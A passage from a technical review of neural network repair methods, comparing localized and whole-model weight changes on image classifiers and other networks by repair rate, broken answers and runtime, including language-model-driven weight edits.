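| HUDD | All | 1 min | 6 h 46 min | 12 h 6 min |
| 3M-DNN | One layer | 17 s | 49 s | Out of memory |
| INNER | Selected | 35 s | 13 min | 2 h 9 min |
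| Arachne | Selected | 1 min | 19 min | 7 h 41 min |
| CARE | Selected | 4 min | 20 min | 65 h 6 min |
| I-REPAIR | Selected | 17 min | 36 min | 144 h 30 min |

The layer methods took seconds or a few minutes when they worked. On ImageNet, neuron methods produced both the fastest and the slowest repair. Apricot is slow because it has to train its 20 submodels first.

These are total times, so they don't show how long localization took. Localization alone can take many hours on ImageNet photographs, as CARE's did in the SHARPEN experiments.

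Restricting gradient training to a few weights also saves only part of the training time, because every step still runs the whole network forward. Qi and colleagues trained three networks on Tiny-ImageNet and found that training a single neuron took 62% to 75% as long as training all the weights.

### The decline on larger networks

Repairs worked best on the small MNIST digit classifier. Apricot fixed more than 70% of its failures and raised its accuracy by 1.18%, but fixed only 2.62% of failures on CIFAR-10S and ruined the ImageNet network. Arachne's repair rate was 12.70% on MNIST, 5.42% on CIFAR-10, 4.29% on CIFAR-10S and 0.34% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning methods such as FSGMix and DeepRepair performed better on ImageNet than the methods that search for new weights.

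You et al. attribute the decline to model complexity. That is plausible for search, which has to find good values in a network where a handful of weights has little influence. But each network in the study has its own data set, so the number of classes, image difficulty and starting accuracy also change with the network. Complexity here means the number of layers, and DenseNet121 has the most layers but only about 8 million weights, compared with about 11 million in ResNet18. The experiments show that existing methods do badly on ImageNet, but they don't show which of these differences explains this.

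### What else differed between the groups

The group averages would isolate the effect of localization only if the methods were otherwise alike, and they are not.

The layer group is the least informative, with two methods and six usable results, none on ImageNet. REASSURE adds new parts to the network instead of changing an existing layer. 3M-DNN was designed to spread a change over several layers, but You et al. let it repair only one part of each network because the full search takes too much computation. They tested 16 of the 36 methods they found, leaving out PRDNN and APRNN.

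The averages also leave out failed repairs, which favors the whole-model methods. Of the 80 possible combinations, 17 gave no usable result. In five, all whole-model repairs, the repaired network lost more than 10% of its accuracy (Editable Training on three data sets, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet). In the other 12, a localized method crashed or did not fit the network or the data. Counting every attempt, 10 of 30 whole-model repairs fixed more than 5% of the failures without losing accuracy, compared with 1 of 50 localized ones. This gap is too large for the missing results to explain.

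Access to data may explain more of the difference. FSGMix and DeepRepair fine-tune on an enlarged training set, and HUDD and HybridRepair add new images. I-REPAIR was built for engineers who have no training set and only a few examples. With more data, a method has a better chance of learning a correction that generalizes to new inputs, and it has more examples of the behavior it should preserve.

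Some of the gains may not be due to repair. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, trained a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 94% accuracy by ordinary means, while the VGG16 in You and colleagues' study started at 86.22%. A network with that much room for improvement may get better with any further training. Tokui and colleagues made the same point about their own networks, which they had trained for only ten epochs. To isolate the benefit of repair, a study would need to compare the repaired network with one trained further on the original data for the same length of time, and none of the 16 methods was tested this way.

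How a method changes the weights also matters. The next table compares seven methods by average negative flip rate. The averages for Editable Training and INNER come from the paper's results for each data set.

| Method | Weights it may change | How it changes them | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRepair | All | Fine-tuning | 0.48% |
| Apricot | All | Moving toward submodels | 2.25% |
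| Editable Training | All | Retraining with a new objective | 6.43% |
| VeRe | Selected | Optimization with a verifier's bounds | 0.06% |
| Arachne | Selected | Search | 0.48% |
| INNER | Selected | Training | 3.89% |
| I-REPAIR | Selected | Training | 4.05% |

DeepRepair changes every weight and Arachne changes only a few, but both broke the same share of answers. The two neuron methods that use training broke about eight times as many as Arachne. The spread within each group is much wider than the difference between the group averages, so side effects probably depend more on the update method than on how many weights it can change.

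Finally, the study covers only ordinary misclassification. It excludes backdoors and fairness because those would need different measures and benchmarks. Sun and colleagues designed CARE to repair those two kinds of problem. An ordinary classifier's errors mix many unrelated confusions, so there is little reason to expect a few neurons to account for them all.

### Why papers on localized methods report the opposite

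Tokui and colleagues tested both kinds of task, so their results best explain the disagreement. In the first task, correcting any misclassified image counted as a success. In the second, the repair had to correct one kind of error: cats mistaken for dogs on CIFAR-10, and shirts mistaken for T-shirts on Fashion-MNIST. They compared NeuRecover with retraining and with Arachne, which they had to reimplement from its paper. The table gives averages over nine networks for the first task and six for the second.

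| Task and measure | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error: repair rate | 11.1% | 13.6% | 29.1% |
| Any error: break rate | 3.8% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Any error: change in accuracy | −0.6 points | −5.3 points | +1.4 points |
| One kind of error: repair rate | 5.9% | 36.5% | 18.3% |
| One kind of error: break rate | 0.9% | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| One kind of error: change in accuracy | 0.0 points | −3.6 points | +0.1 points |

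When fixing any error counted as a repair, retraining had a better repair rate and better accuracy than NeuRecover on all nine networks, and NeuRecover's advantage in break rate was small. Tokui and colleagues suggest that retraining can succeed by fixing whichever errors are easiest. It can't do this when the target is one kind of error, and in that setting it broke more than six times as many answers as NeuRecover on average.

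NeuRecover still fixed fewer of the targeted errors than retraining. On the VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, for example, it corrected about 16 of 339 targeted images and broke about 40 others. Retraining corrected about 59 and broke about 400, but it also fixed so many untargeted errors that accuracy rose by 1.2 points, compared with 0.3 for NeuRecover. An engineer who wants the most accurate network would choose retraining, but one who has to investigate every new failure would probably prefer NeuRecover or no repair.

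Arachne's results show that localizing a repair does not by itself limit the damage. Arachne fixed more of the targeted errors than the other two methods, but it also broke more correct answers. Tokui and colleagues traced much of the difference between the two localized methods to the fitness function, which is part of the search rather than the choice of which weights to change.

Their comparison also puts global repair at a disadvantage, because retraining restarted from the network's initial state. Two training runs can produce networks with similar accuracy that still give different answers on many inputs. Fine-tuning usually changes fewer answers, as DeepRepair's low negative flip rate suggests. Comparing a localized repair only with retraining from scratch therefore tends to exaggerate the side effects of changing every weight.

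The benefit of NNrepair, a localized method from Usman and colleagues, also depended on the task, and was far greater against backdoors than against ordinary errors. A backdoor is one consistent failure, so a single change can correct thousands of inputs.

### Experiments that vary only the free weights

An experiment that isolates the effect of localization must change only which weights can be updated, keeping the data, objective and update method fixed. Qi and colleagues came close to this in a preliminary test. Training the whole network beat training a single neuron, layer or block in two of three networks on CIFAR-10. It did so in all three on Tiny-ImageNet, but the advantage was small. Training the whole network raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.41 points, while training a smaller part changed it by −0.09 to +0.15. They did not report how many answers each repair broke.

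Pasichnyk tested whether it matters which part of a network an engineer retrains, using a ResNet-18 that misclassified 453 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Pasichnyk divided the network into seven groups of layers and retrained every combination of three groups, 35 in all, for 30 epochs with the same settings. The best combination reduced the number of errors by 18, and the worst increased it by 20.

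Repairing the three groups with the largest gradients on misclassified images reduced the errors by 7, which ranked 11th of the 35 choices. A random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. The gradients also had an unfair advantage, because they were computed on the same test images used to measure the result. But choices that included the group with the largest gradient reduced errors by 6.2 on average, while the others increased them by 1.4, and the most harmful choices consisted mainly of groups with small gradients. In this network, gradient size was more useful for identifying groups to leave alone than for finding the best ones to repair.

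Pasichnyk also compared retraining whole groups of layers with retraining individual weights, choosing both by a score that a special training method records for every weight. Retraining the three highest-scoring groups fixed 62 errors and caused 40. Retraining individual weights did worse: the top 30% fixed 42 errors and caused 59, and the top 15% fixed 46 and caused 56. These differences are small, however. When Pasichnyk retrained the same three groups for the comparison of all 35, the net reduction was 9 errors instead of 22.

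In a test outside repair, too, it mattered which weights were changed as well as how many. *Physics-Informed Learning of Probabilistic Gegenbauer Reconstruction for Transport-Dominated Problems* (2026) adapts a network used in flow simulations to new data. Fine-tuning only the network's final, fully connected part, about 20% of the weights, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning everything, while fine-tuning only the convolutional layers did worse.

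The clearest evidence for restricting a repair comes from particle physics. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) studied a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. The model had a narrow flaw. It normally recognized 80% of the jets from a particle called the W boson, but adding one photon with a thousandth of the jet's momentum, which should make almost no difference, reduced this to 54%.

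They fine-tuned the model with an objective that penalized both this sensitivity and changes to the model's other behavior. Updating all the weights of the model's body and classifier removed most of the sensitivity, but it also more than halved the model's response to real physical changes, such as a wider jet. When they updated only the attention modules and a small related network, the model kept 90% of that response and only 6% of the unwanted sensitivity, a larger reduction than they needed. The restricted update also limited the form of each change, using low-rank matrices with few free parameters, so the choice of location may not fully explain the better result.

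Two other repairs of the same model show that a smaller edit can do more harm. The table gives how much of the flaw remained and the model's response to physical changes, where 1 means the same as before the repair.

| Repair | Parameters changed | Flaw remaining | Response to physical changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted fine-tuning | 63,240 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Edit by a language model | 10,122 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
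| Removal of three internal features | 1,533 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

The smallest edit removed three features that the model used to detect faint particles. It left more of the flaw than the other two repairs did, and it weakened the useful response more. No repair changed accuracy on ordinary jets by more than 0.06 points, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

### A good location can need a different update

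The second row of that table is an example of weight-space programming, in which a language model reads a network's weights and writes new values for some of them, without training. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, used it to separate where to change a network from how to change it. Their networks have 433 parameters and decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. They planted flaws in 18 networks through the training data, for example by teaching a network to ignore one of the four rules it should follow.

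The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, found the flaw in 16 of the networks and repaired all 16 by changing a median of three parameters. In 14 of them, the repair broke none of about 417,000 test decisions, and in the other two it broke 2 and 18. Random edits of the same size left about half of the failures unfixed and did serious damage elsewhere.

Fine-tuning all the weights worked almost as well. With 200,000 correctly labeled requests and the networks' original training schedule, it changed nearly every parameter and repaired all 18 networks, breaking a median of three decisions and at most 114. The examples covered the whole range of possible requests, so training protected correct decisions almost everywhere. The jet model's fine-tuning did not protect behavior outside its objective. This suggests that global repair is dangerous mainly when the data leave much of the network's behavior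 unprotected. The localized edit was still easier to inspect here, because a physicist can read three changed numbers but not 433.

In a first set of four networks, Nusrat and Nusrat then let gradient training change only the units that the language model had edited, which hold 22 to 66 parameters. Training did not find good settings for those parameters, although the language model had already written some. Most of the edited units were almost never active, so they provided almost no gradient. When training used active units instead, the best run corrected 78% of the targeted failures and changed between 128 and 1,952 other decisions.

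A set of weights can therefore be feasible but still a poor choice for a particular update method. The language model could use inactive units because it calculated their new weights directly, sometimes in the millions. But repairs with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way to save computation. In most of these cases, the network sent every request to automated planning.

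Direct edits can do more damage on larger tasks. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models made targeted edits to image classifiers, and accuracy on the full test sets fell by 3 to 4 points.

Overall accuracy can also miss damage close to the repaired failure. *PatchBench* (2026) tests methods that correct language models by changing their activations during use, without editing any weights. One method lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by only 0.07 points in one model and 0.52 in another. But on harmless inputs similar to those it was meant to correct, the share of behavior it preserved fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. The averages in You and colleagues' study would not reveal such damage, because they count every test input equally, however close it is to the failures.
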